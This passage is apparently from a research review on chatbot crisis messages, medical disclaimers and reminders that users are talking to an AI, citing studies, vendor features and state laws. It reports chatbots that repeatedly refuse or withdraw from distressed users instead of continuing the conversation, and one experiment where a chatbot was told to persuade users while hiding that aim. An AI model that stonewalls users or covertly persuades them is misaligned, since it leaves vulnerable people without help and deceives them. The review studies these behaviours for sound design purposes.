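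There is no direct evidence on reactance to crisis messages. The closest study is *The impact of attitudes as a mediator* (2015), in which people with a greater sense of autonomy were less inclined to seek help for self-injury, apparently because they had more negative attitudes towards seeking help. But nobody in that study pressed them to get help, so it didn't test how people respond to pressure.

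Help negation may have several causes. *Predictors of not wanting to seek help or information for suicide thoughts* (2025) suggests that people who have failed to get help before may come to see asking as futile. A helpline number may then remind them of those failed attempts.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed chatbot users and found a pattern that resembles help negation. The researchers asked 202 American adults with recent mental health problems to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Three replies offered resources or a handoff to a person, and three kept the conversation going. They scored each participant's preference from −3 (always ranked conversation higher) to +3 (always ranked resources or a handoff higher).

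| Group | Average preference for resources or a handoff |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 |

So the people most likely to see a crisis message when it applies to them were the least keen on it. But a score of +0.07 means they liked the two kinds of reply about equally. They didn't reject resources, and designers who have never been suicidal may just overestimate how welcome a referral is.

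### What people did after turning to a chatbot in a crisis

Ajmani and colleagues asked the 53 people in their survey to describe one memorable time they turned to a chatbot in a crisis. They also interviewed 16 experts. Six were clinicians, and most of the other ten were advocates for particular communities.

Of the respondents, 32% said they couldn't reach a professional or someone they knew at the time, 33% feared that people would judge them, and 26% didn't want to be a burden. A helpline is open at night, so it should suit the first group better than the other two.

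None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested it. One was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". They went to sleep without calling.

The absence of callers among the 53 is weak evidence that the referrals put people off. Only four of them said they were actively suicidal when they turned to the chatbot, and the paper gives no count of how many received a helpline number. Calls are also rare. The American search ads described earlier produced about one call for every 163 displays. At that rate, 53 people would make about 0.3 calls in total, so a sample this small would probably contain no callers even if the referrals put nobody off.

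Most respondents did something constructive after the conversation, with 22% using a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% seeking professional care and 18% talking to someone they knew. One person calmed down enough to wait until morning and call their regular therapist. An operator that counted only helpline calls would have missed all of this. These are people's own accounts, though. Since 79% of respondents were satisfied with the chatbot, the survey may also have missed people who had a bad experience and stopped using it.

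Varadarajan and colleagues found similar motives in their larger sample. The most common reason for choosing AI over a person was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62.4%), followed by worry about being judged or misunderstood (53.0%). About a fifth (21.3%) feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's who would have nobody to look after him if the participant were hospitalized. A phone number or a sentence saying that help is available doesn't solve that problem.

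Many of these people already had help. In the same survey, 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. A message telling them to see a professional gives them no new information and may sound as if the chatbot hasn't been paying attention.

### How users and professionals rate refusals

Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. The researchers asked about refusals, which they defined broadly as any reply that fails to engage with a request in the way the context calls for, including a flat "I can't help with that" or a change of subject. Many refusals end with a referral, but the ratings cover more than crisis messages.

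In the survey, people read examples of refusals and rated their psychological impact on a 7-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Ratings varied a lot within each group. If each person counts as one observation, the standard error of the 0.43-point gap is about 0.5, so the gap may be due to chance.

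Both groups together rated the impact at 3.49 over the first minutes and hours and 4.07 over days or longer. That fits the idea that a refusal hurts at first and seems more reasonable later. But these ratings are mostly guesses about other people's reactions, since only 13 of the 32 users had ever received a refusal.

The examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, where, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, people are more likely to describe a bad experience than a good one. This probably lowered the ratings. If people rated even these examples as roughly neutral, they might have rated a typical refusal as mildly helpful.

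The interviews give a better idea of how strong the reaction can be. One man felt he was losing a friend when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject with him. Another felt "infantilized" when a chatbot told him to see a doctor, because he already knew he could. A woman with a disability said suggestions such as taking a walk could cause more distress. These accounts are detailed and believable, but Tang and colleagues interviewed only six users, all volunteers.

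### A chatbot that stopped inviting people to talk

A chatbot can also seem to reject someone without refusing anything. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, tested whether a chatbot seemed to reject users as they disclosed more. In July 2025, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, a model with public code and training data. Each of the client's seven messages introduced a new risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. The therapists then judged each reply.

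The model invited the user to keep talking about the problem in only 14% of 829 replies. By the seventh message, an invitation was 16% as likely as at the first. For a user who disclosed self-harm, the estimated chance fell to 0.8%. The model nearly always expressed empathy and told the user to seek support, so a test that checked only for those would have missed the drop in invitations.

Judd and colleagues call this withdrawal in response to risk, but their design can't show that risk was the cause, because every message both added a risk factor and made the conversation longer. The model might have stopped inviting people to talk just as quickly in a long conversation about moving house. Comparing these conversations with others of the same length but no new risk factors would have separated the two explanations. The model also became more attentive in one respect, acknowledging the risk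 more often as the disclosures mounted.

Users can also write another message without being invited to. Therapists consider the invitation good practice, but no real users took part, so nobody knows whether they would have felt rejected without it.

Most newer chatbots behave differently. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each referral, up to ten times. All 17 referred the user to outside help, nearly always in the first reply. After a refusal, 14 offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies. The other three did so in 0.7%, 1.4% and 26.3%.

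| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals (conversations) | Offered to continue (replies after a refusal) | Asked about safety (replies after a refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 94.6% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash comes closest to what frustrated the respondent in Ajmani and colleagues' survey, since it kept repeating the referral and hardly ever offered to keep talking. GPT-5.6 Luna also repeated the referral, but without closing the conversation. If people feel rejected mainly because the referral replaces the conversation, the two chatbots should affect them very differently, even though both would score well on a test that counts referrals.

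Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to get outside help, only 2.0% asked what made that difficult. The user's refusals followed a fixed script whatever the chatbot wrote, so the study can't show whether asking would have changed anyone's mind.

### Why many professionals would refer people anyway

The professionals in Tang and colleagues' study generally supported referring people to human care, but they knew that a referral can hurt. One said a bare crisis number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Another argued that nobody can predict how a user will interpret any reply, so the safest choice is to defer to people trained for the situation.

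That argument is strongest when the chatbot is unreliable and the user can easily reach good care. It is weaker when the user won't call, because the alternative to the chatbot may be no conversation. The professionals were also judging written examples, and they had more reason than most people to trust professional care.

The crisis line number helps some people, including some who resent it at first. The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided ChatGPT had been right to tell him to get help, and wished he had listened sooner. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, which he thought made the advice easier to accept.

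People who use chatbots for support don't generally want the resources removed, either. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked for rankings of possible responses, the top choice was acknowledging what the user had said and then showing standard crisis resources, ahead of showing the resources immediately. People disagreed most about connecting the user to a human straight away, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

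They seem to object more to generic text than to referrals. About 81% of participants had received generic or repetitive replies from a chatbot, and 64% of those said a chatbot shouldn't reply like that. People who got more of these replies also reported more bad outcomes afterwards. The replies may have upset them, or people who were already struggling may have noticed such replies more.

The same survey provides a rough check on whether referrals drive people away from care. If they did, people who got more of them should have been less likely to contact a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no link, with a plausible range of 0.66 to 1.86. The data don't show a benefit or a harm, but they don't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

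### Asking about suicide doesn't seem to raise the risk

Research on people gives little support for the fear that talking about suicide makes it more likely, a fear that may lead some designers to prefer a quick handoff. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled 13 articles that followed people after they were assessed for suicidal thoughts, and found no significant harm. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* describes the newest evidence, a 2026 study by Hennefield and colleagues that repeatedly screened children, including some who had already had suicidal thoughts.

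Talking about suicide may even help. According to the review *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* (2019), discussing it with patients often reduces their distress. In one small study the review cites, 17 of 20 patients with bipolar disorder said they didn't find the subject distressing. Judd and colleagues also cite a review of nearly 50 years of trials, in which treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it.

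These findings remove one reason for a chatbot to change the subject and make it unlikely that the word "suicide" in a banner gives people the idea. They don't show that a canned message is harmless. In most of this research, a person asked the question and presumably listened to the answer, whereas a banner contains no question. People who feel alienated also object to the message ending or interrupting the conversation in which they had admitted to suicidal thoughts, not to it causing those thoughts.

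### How common alienation is, and experiments on wording

The interviews leave little doubt that alienation happens, but they can't show how often. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through a mental health charity, and both Tang and colleagues and Siddals and colleagues relied on volunteers who wanted to talk about chatbots. None of these studies tracked whether people who felt dismissed later avoided help or harmed themselves.

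In the first section's invented example, the message would lose half its benefit if it discouraged 1% of the at-risk people who noticed it from getting help, and above 2% it would do more harm than good. If the frustrated respondent was the only one of the 53 whom a referral discouraged, and the sample was random, the true rate could be anywhere from well below 1% to about 10%, so we can't tell whether it exceeds 2%. The calculation should also count only people who give up on help, who are much rarer than people who get frustrated.

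An experiment that randomised the wording of a chatbot's crisis message and asked people whether they felt dismissed would be much more informative, but none seems to exist. The nearest study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), compared ways of refusing a request. The form of the refusal influenced people's opinions more than any other factor examined, and people preferred replies that gave them part of what they had asked for. But the participants weren't in a crisis. They were playing a role and judging prewritten exchanges of one message and one reply.

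The Dutch helpline trial randomised its wording but didn't measure whether people felt heard. Slightly more people quit when the text was tailored to them, possibly by chance, so a more personal text may not keep people from leaving.

A chatbot operator could start with a simpler comparison that needs no new text. After users turn down a referral, the operator could randomly assign them to see the number repeated in every reply or kept visible at the edge of the screen while the conversation continues. If repetition alienates people, more of the first group should leave or say they felt dismissed.

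## Judge the other boilerplate: disclaimers and reminders that the user is talking to an AI

A chatbot may say that it isn't a doctor, that the user should consult a professional, or that its answer may be wrong. Some apps also periodically remind users that they are talking to a machine. These messages offer no helpline, and operators use each kind for a different purpose.

| Insert | What it is supposed to change |
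|---|---|
| "I am not a doctor" | Trust, so that the user gives the answer less weight than a doctor's |
| "Consult a professional" | Care-seeking, so that the user sees someone who can examine them |
| "This may be wrong" | Reliance, so that the user checks the answer before acting on it |
| "You are talking to an AI" | Attachment, so that the user doesn't come to depend on the chatbot as they would on a person |

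An insert can fail at one of these and still succeed at another. For example, someone who completely believes a chatbot's diagnosis may still book an appointment because the chatbot suggested it.

### How common medical disclaimers are

In the best-known count, medical disclaimers fell steeply from one year's models to the next. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted the answers that said the model was not a medical professional. The share was 26.3% for the 2022 model, then 12.4%, 7.5% and 0.97% for models from 2023, 2024 and 2025.

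The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health. The 2024 figure is an average of rates that ranged from 2.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 57.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In 2025, all four models tested had rates of 2.1% or lower.

Sharma and colleagues also report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05% of answers to questions about medical images, but the second number doesn't fit their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. The published rates for the four 2025 models average about 10%.

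More importantly, they did not count advice to consult a physician as a disclaimer. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. In July 2025 they gave four models 227 questions that real patients had asked about undiagnosed symptoms. About 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional, and fewer than 1% contained neither a disclaimer nor a referral.

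Grok 3 never included a disclaimer in the first study, but in the second it told the user to see a professional, sometimes urgently, in 89% of its answers. The questions also differed, but most of the gap probably comes from what each study counted as a disclaimer. So statements like "I am not a doctor" had nearly disappeared by 2025, but answers to people who described symptoms still almost always advised seeing a doctor.

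Later counts also vary with the task. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested models such as ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on low back pain. Disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of the 250 text answers but 28% of the 50 answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found rates between 0% and 12% for the same model on mammograms. Anyone who quotes a disclaimer rate should therefore say what counted as a disclaimer and what the user had asked.

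### Whether they appear on the right answers

A disclaimer on every answer can't help a user tell a risky answer from a safe one, but the wording of a referral does give some information about how urgent the problem is. Across the four models that Reis and colleagues tested, only 15 of the 213 urgent referrals (7%) went to patients with low-urgency problems, although those patients sent a third of the questions. Only 4 of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions lacked a clear instruction to see a professional.

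An ordinary "see a doctor" is much less informative, because most of the models usually gave it even for problems that the raters thought a patient could manage at first with online advice. Clinics would see many patients who didn't need to come if people followed it every time, but if people learn to ignore it, it won't help those who need a doctor.

Disclaimers don't reliably mark wrong answers either. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented eye emergencies and found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. Sharma and colleagues did find fewer disclaimers from models that read medical images more accurately. But newer models tend to be more accurate, and developers may have dropped the disclaimers over the same years for some other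 reason.

### Whether disclaimers change what people do

The clearest effect comes from an older and very small experiment. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), 32 people asked four simulated voice assistants about medicines. Every answer was dangerous for the situation described, and half ended with a sentence saying that the information was not an alternative to a doctor's advice. People said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 trials with the disclaimer (30%) and 4 of the 64 without it (6%).

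That is a large difference, but these people only said what they would do, and they had just heard a sentence about doctors. In 54 of the 128 trials, they still planned to follow the dangerous advice.

The assistants also repeated each question before answering it, correctly half the time and in garbled form the other half. People chose to follow the advice in 33 of the trials with a correct version and 21 of those with a garbled one. Unlike a standard disclaimer, the garbled version gave them a specific reason to doubt that answer. A chatbot that repeats the question correctly can therefore make bad advice more convincing.

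In interviews with Bickmore and colleagues, one participant liked the disclaimer because real companies always have one, and another thought it was there to protect the company. A third said it made her wonder why she was wasting her time with the assistant when she should be asking a professional.

Newer studies found less benefit from disclaimers. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on scientific information written by AI. In one, a basic disclaimer made no difference, but people rated the text as more credible when a disclaimer described either the AI's strengths or its limitations. A warning about limitations could therefore have the opposite of its intended effect.

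One possible reason is that admitting a weakness seems honest. Some of the 52 people surveyed in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) took disclaimers that way. But people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for people who had seen one, so the question can't have measured influence very well.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and rashes. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to 89% for those without. The researchers didn't randomise the disclaimers, and the wording varied, so the overlap doesn't show that disclaimers have no effect.

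People reacted much more to the advice itself, trusting wrong answers about two points less on a seven-point scale. But between 11% and 36%, depending on the answer, still thought the wrong advice was accurate. The 36% was for an answer that dismissed a headache with disturbed vision as probably eye strain. A disclaimer needs to reach the people who believe wrong advice, and none of these studies checked whether anyone later saw a doctor.

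### Labels that identify the chatbot as an AI

The evidence is better for labels that tell people they are talking to an AI. EU law has required these labels since August 2026 for chatbots that deal directly with the public. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. They randomly showed people no label, a prominent AI label, or the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them and to hide that aim.

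| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

The trial was large enough to rule out all but a small effect of the label on persuasion. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt about the chatbot or how manipulative they found the conversation. People had noticed the label, since 97.8% remembered it afterwards.

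The likely reason is that people learned nothing new from the label. At least 98% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI. They did learn something new from the instructions, and the chatbot then persuaded them about half as much. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for written messages.

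Labels can matter when people would otherwise assume that a human wrote the text. Reis and colleagues cite research in which people were more critical of medical advice labelled as AI-generated than of identical advice credited to a human expert. Someone who has opened a chatbot app is unlikely to assume that a human is writing the replies.

### The case for regular reminders

Supporters of regular reminders worry more about attachment than persuasion. *Tool or Companion?* argues that fluent, seemingly empathic replies lead people to treat a chatbot as a social being, and that this may be dangerous for vulnerable users. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders during the conversation instead of a single notice. A user who reads a notice on the first day may forget it after months of intimate conversations.

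The harm these disclaimers and reminders are meant to prevent may be real. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment with 12,365 French adults. Researchers asked half of them to have personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days. They enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they reported more loneliness and less satisfaction with life than the control group, and they ate more meals alone.

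The researchers had asked participants to talk to chatbots, so the participants presumably knew they were talking to an AI. They became lonelier anyway, so this finding doesn't show that reminders would help.

### The case against them

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued in a February 2026 opinion piece that reminding users they are talking to an AI may fail or do harm. They did not run an experiment. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their argument.

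They start from the premise that people who seek out a chatbot for company already know it isn't human and become attached anyway. Interviews support this. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), most users of the companion app Replika described a strong emotional connection but were unsure what the chatbot really was. Some felt morally responsible for it whether or not they thought it had human abilities.

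They also argue that a reminder could strengthen the attachment. People confide in a chatbot partly because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder that no human is listening might therefore encourage them to reveal more. Laestadius told WUWM (2026) that these disclosures lack the legal protection given to disclosures to a doctor or lawyer.

Finally, a reminder may hurt some users. Some are already sad that their companion isn't human, and being reminded may make a lonely person feel more alone. Campos-Castillo raises the possibility that a reminder could lead someone to think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, and cites a young person's final message expressing such a wish. That message shows that someone can have this wish, but not that a reminder caused it or would make it more common.

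### Which of these claims anyone has tested

Neither the claim that reminders protect people nor the claim that they harm isolated people has been tested as a whole. Researchers have tested parts of both, but no published trial seems to have randomly assigned users to get regular reminders or none, then measured their attachment, loneliness or distress.

The nearest experiment suggests that knowing a partner is an AI reduces closeness somewhat. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz et al., 2026), students exchanged personal answers online with a partner for about 15 minutes. Compared with students told that their partner was human, those told it was an AI wrote less and felt less close, though they still developed some closeness.

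But the students in the comparison group believed their partner was human, and few users of a companion app believe that. A reminder only repeats what those users already know, so its effect should be smaller. Kleinert and colleagues also excluded people with mental health problems, who are among those the reminders are meant to protect.

There is some evidence against the idea that people confide more because the listener is a machine. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* covers an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two chatbots and revealed more to the one presented as human. The sample is tiny, and people who choose a companion app may confide for different reasons than people who join a study.

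Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would keep reminders, but they want researchers to find out when apps should send them and when to hold them back, because a reminder may do less harm in a casual chat than when someone is describing their loneliness. According to Michigan State University (2026), they also want studies of the wording and of how reminders affect emotional dependence.

An operator could also change the features that encourage attachment, which a reminder leaves in place. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, points to closely tailored replies, remembered personal details and a stable personality. It recommends that a companion never express jealousy or distress when the user leaves, and that users be able to delete its memories of them.

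### Small costs for very many people

About half of American adults and 64% of teenagers use chatbots, according to a survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Most of them are in no danger when they read a disclaimer. Crisis messages also often reach people who are in no danger, but a disclaimer on every answer isn't targeted at people at risk at all, and it doesn't direct anyone to help.

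Suppose an operator adds a disclaimer to 100 million answers, and each takes two seconds to read or skip. That uses about 56,000 hours of people's time. Suppose also that 1 reader in 10,000 was about to act on dangerously wrong advice, and that the disclaimer makes 5% of those readers check first. It then helps 500 people, at a cost of about 111 hours each. (All of these rates are invented.)

If the operator instead showed the disclaimer only on the riskiest 1% of answers, and those answers held half of the danger, it would help 250 people, and users would spend about two hours reading disclaimers for each person helped. Even 111 hours might be worth spending to prevent a serious injury. But the 5% could be far too high, and if the true figure is zero, any time spent reading the disclaimer is wasted. Constant disclaimers may also train people to skip the rest of the boilerplate, including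 a crisis message.

Reminders may burden the people they are supposed to protect more than other users. A lonely person who talks to a companion chatbot every night could lose some of the comfort they came for, while someone who uses a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet loses a second or two.

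## Decide what a chatbot should say, and when

### What the companies do now

In the big chatbots, the model writes some crisis messages in its replies, and the interface adds others.

Anthropic trains Claude to point distressed users towards human support and gives it standing instructions for such conversations. A separate classifier triggers a banner and, according to Anthropic's published protocol, also looks for people asking how to help someone else in distress. ThroughLine maintains the list of helplines. The protocol describes this detection only for Anthropic's own consumer app, so a company that builds a product on Claude shouldn't assume that the banner is included.

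*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes two levels of message in Google's chatbot Gemini. If a conversation suggests that someone may need information about mental health, Gemini shows a panel titled "Help is available". If the conversation suggests a suicide or self-harm crisis, Gemini lets the user call, text or chat with a hotline in one touch, and keeps this option visible for the rest of the conversation. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude and found that it also lets people call or text 988 directly from the platform. ChatGPT shows local helplines too. None of these companies seems to have published figures on how many people use these options.

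OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how ChatGPT can also alert someone the user knows. An adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short notice that self-harm came up but doesn't see any of the chat.

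These alerts could help people who would never call a stranger, since a friend may get in touch even if the user does nothing. Human review should also remove some false alarms. But many people confide in chatbots because they don't want to burden anyone, so they may not want to nominate a friend. Others may write less openly once they know a friend could hear about it. OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide, but that doesn't show that these alerts do.

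The feature also works only for people who set it up in advance. NPR had trouble finding it in September 2026, and setting it up may be difficult for someone in crisis, according to Chatterjee (2026) in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*.

### What the law requires

New York and California both regulate AI companions, roughly chatbots that can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user. New York Legislature's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) bars anyone from offering one without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. New York Legislature's *Notifications* (2026) also requires operators to tell users they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and every three hours.

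California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) also requires a protocol with crisis referrals, and operators have to publish its details. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

These laws may apply to general assistants as well as companion apps, because California and Washington define a companion by what a system can do, whether or not companionship is its main purpose (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*).

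| State | In effect | Yearly count of referrals | Who can sue the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Already | None | The attorney general |
| California | Already | Sent to the state, from July 2027 | Injured users |
| Oregon | January 2027 | Published by the operator | Injured users |
| Washington | January 2027 | Published by the operator | Injured users |

The penalties also differ. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. In California, an injured user can claim $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater.

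More states have followed, and MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve with such laws by mid-2026, though it names only eleven. All of the laws require crisis referrals. In September, California passed a law that requires chatbot developers to publish yearly child safety risk assessments and submit to independent audits. In October, New York banned chatbots from encouraging self-harm or building emotional dependency in users under 18, with penalties of up to $25,000 (Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026)).

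The table shows how many referrals were issued, not how many people contacted a service or felt better. California's report can include "only the information listed" in the law, so an operator that had measured whether its referrals helped would have to publish the results elsewhere. An earlier draft of the law would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to undergo independent audits. The public could then at least have compared detections with referrals.

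A count of referrals is nearly impossible to interpret by itself. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 20,930 people out of a million, and 960 of those flagged were at risk. Its operator would report 20,930 referrals whether all of those people called a helpline or none did. If the chatbot gave each person the helpline number five times and every repeat counted, the total would be 104,650. A rising count could mean more users are in danger, the classifier flags people more readily, or the chatbot repeats itself more.

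### How readily to show the message

The law requires covered chatbots to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but it doesn't set a threshold for how likely it must be that someone has expressed them. A lower threshold misses fewer people but causes more false alarms. Nobody has measured how much harm false alarms do, so the evidence doesn't support a particular threshold.

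An operator can use more than one response, as Google does with Gemini. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study wanted several levels of response and a chatbot that works with users to understand what they mean. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside recommends first finding out whether someone plans to act today or has thoughts that come and go, then matching the reply to the urgency.

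For an ambiguous message, the lightest response would be to ask, "Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" Research on people suggests that asking doesn't raise the risk. Some users will deny having these thoughts, though, so the chatbot should keep checking for signs of risk after a "no."

Better information can also improve detection without a lower threshold. ChatGPT now keeps "safety summaries", short temporary notes about earlier signs of serious risk. In OpenAI's tests of risk that emerged across several conversations, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 39%. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries. The tests scored whole replies, not helpline referrals. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, so it's hard to tell how many failures remained.

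No threshold will satisfy every expert. When OpenAI had clinicians rate chatbot replies about mental health, the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

### In the reply or in a banner

A banner's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on what the model writes. Models make far fewer referrals when they play a character, and they sometimes give a helpline for the wrong country. A banner with its own classifier and a maintained directory can avoid both problems. It also keeps boilerplate out of the reply, which matters to users who feel that such text spoils the chatbot's voice.

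The reply's main advantage over a banner is that people are already reading it. They may overlook a banner, as the students did with the small disinformation labels. A reply can also explain why a service might suit the person, which a fixed banner can't.

There is fairly good evidence that models leave out referrals or get them wrong, because several studies have tested this directly. The evidence about what users notice comes from other kinds of warnings, and no published trial seems to have compared the same helpline in a reply and in a banner. Until one does, an operator could put the helpline number in the interface and let the model mention it in its own words. The operator should also tell the model when the banner is on the screen, so that it doesn't present the same number as new.

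### Once or every time

In February 2026, a draft of the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) would have required chatbots to keep responding with a helpline until the user stopped expressing suicidal thoughts. The final version, a few weeks later, instead requires a referral, followed by "additional intervention" if the thoughts continue. The bill doesn't define that intervention, but it requires operators to use clinical best practices to decide what it should be.

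The final version seems better. Under the February draft, a user who was tired of seeing the number could have stopped it from appearing by no longer mentioning suicide, which is the opposite of what a crisis message should encourage. Interviews with users and research on habituation also give reasons to avoid repeating the message, although neither shows how many people the repetition puts off.

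Giving the helpline number more than once may still be worthwhile, because someone who ignored it at the start of the conversation may want it an hour later, when it has scrolled out of sight. Keeping a button on the screen, as Gemini does, solves this without repeating the number in the replies. The model could then mention the helpline again only when something changes, for example if the user mentions a plan. This is a reasonable compromise, but nobody has tested it against repeating the number every time.

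### Stop the conversation or continue it

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's original draft went further and would have required chatbots to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expressed suicidal thoughts. Legislators dropped this requirement too, but there are serious arguments for it.

A longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to make a mistake. In tests by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer scenarios. The longer scenarios may also have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap. Newer models have since replaced this one.

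Another concern is that a chatbot can take the place of people who could help. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided in ChatGPT for months and died by suicide in 2025. ChatGPT had recommended 988, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her therapist didn't know she was suicidal, and her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to others. Her mother may be right, but Sophie might have told nobody even without a chatbot. The French experiment on loneliness is better evidence that regular personal conversations with a chatbot can have a downside, though it didn't study people in a crisis.

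However, most people who see a helpline number don't call it. If the chatbot stops, they lose the conversation and often gain nothing. Ajmani and colleagues argue that turning to a chatbot in a crisis is already a form of seeking help, and that a responsible reply makes the person more ready to take a positive step, such as contacting someone, and less likely to do anything harmful. Users have also described feeling abandoned when a chatbot refused to continue. This evidence is based on what people said they felt and did, and nobody has randomly assigned people in distress to a chatbot that stops or one that continues.

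Continuing the conversation seems the better default, because stopping has an immediate downside and helps only if the person calls a helpline, which usually doesn't happen. But the chatbot should refuse any information about methods, ask about safety and work towards contact with a person. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a human trained to assess the risk. For a person in acute crisis, Whiteside suggests a reply that focuses on getting through the next ten minutes, connects them to 988 and offers calming steps during the call. Wilcox and Whiteside are giving expert opinions, not reporting trial results.

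### A generic list or one fitting option

A list lets users choose and still works if the system has misjudged what they need. It also gives them an alternative when one service is busy. A single option takes less effort to read and act on, which may matter because people in a suicidal crisis often find it hard to think through a problem. Whiteside compares this state to tunnel vision.

Participants in Tang and colleagues' study wanted resources that fit the user's situation. Whether a resource takes calls or texts probably matters too, since people in the ResourceBot study who asked for a place to call or text mostly wanted to text. But no study covered so far compared offering a list of resources with offering just one.

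An operator could show one option first and put the others behind a link. If a user has just written that they can't talk aloud, the first option should be a text line. If the user's preferences are unknown, showing the national line with both call and text buttons is safer than guessing.

### Ask about barriers first, or not

Asking why someone wouldn't use a helpline may reveal a problem the chatbot can solve, but chatbots very rarely ask. The trials of barrier reduction messages give only weak support for asking.

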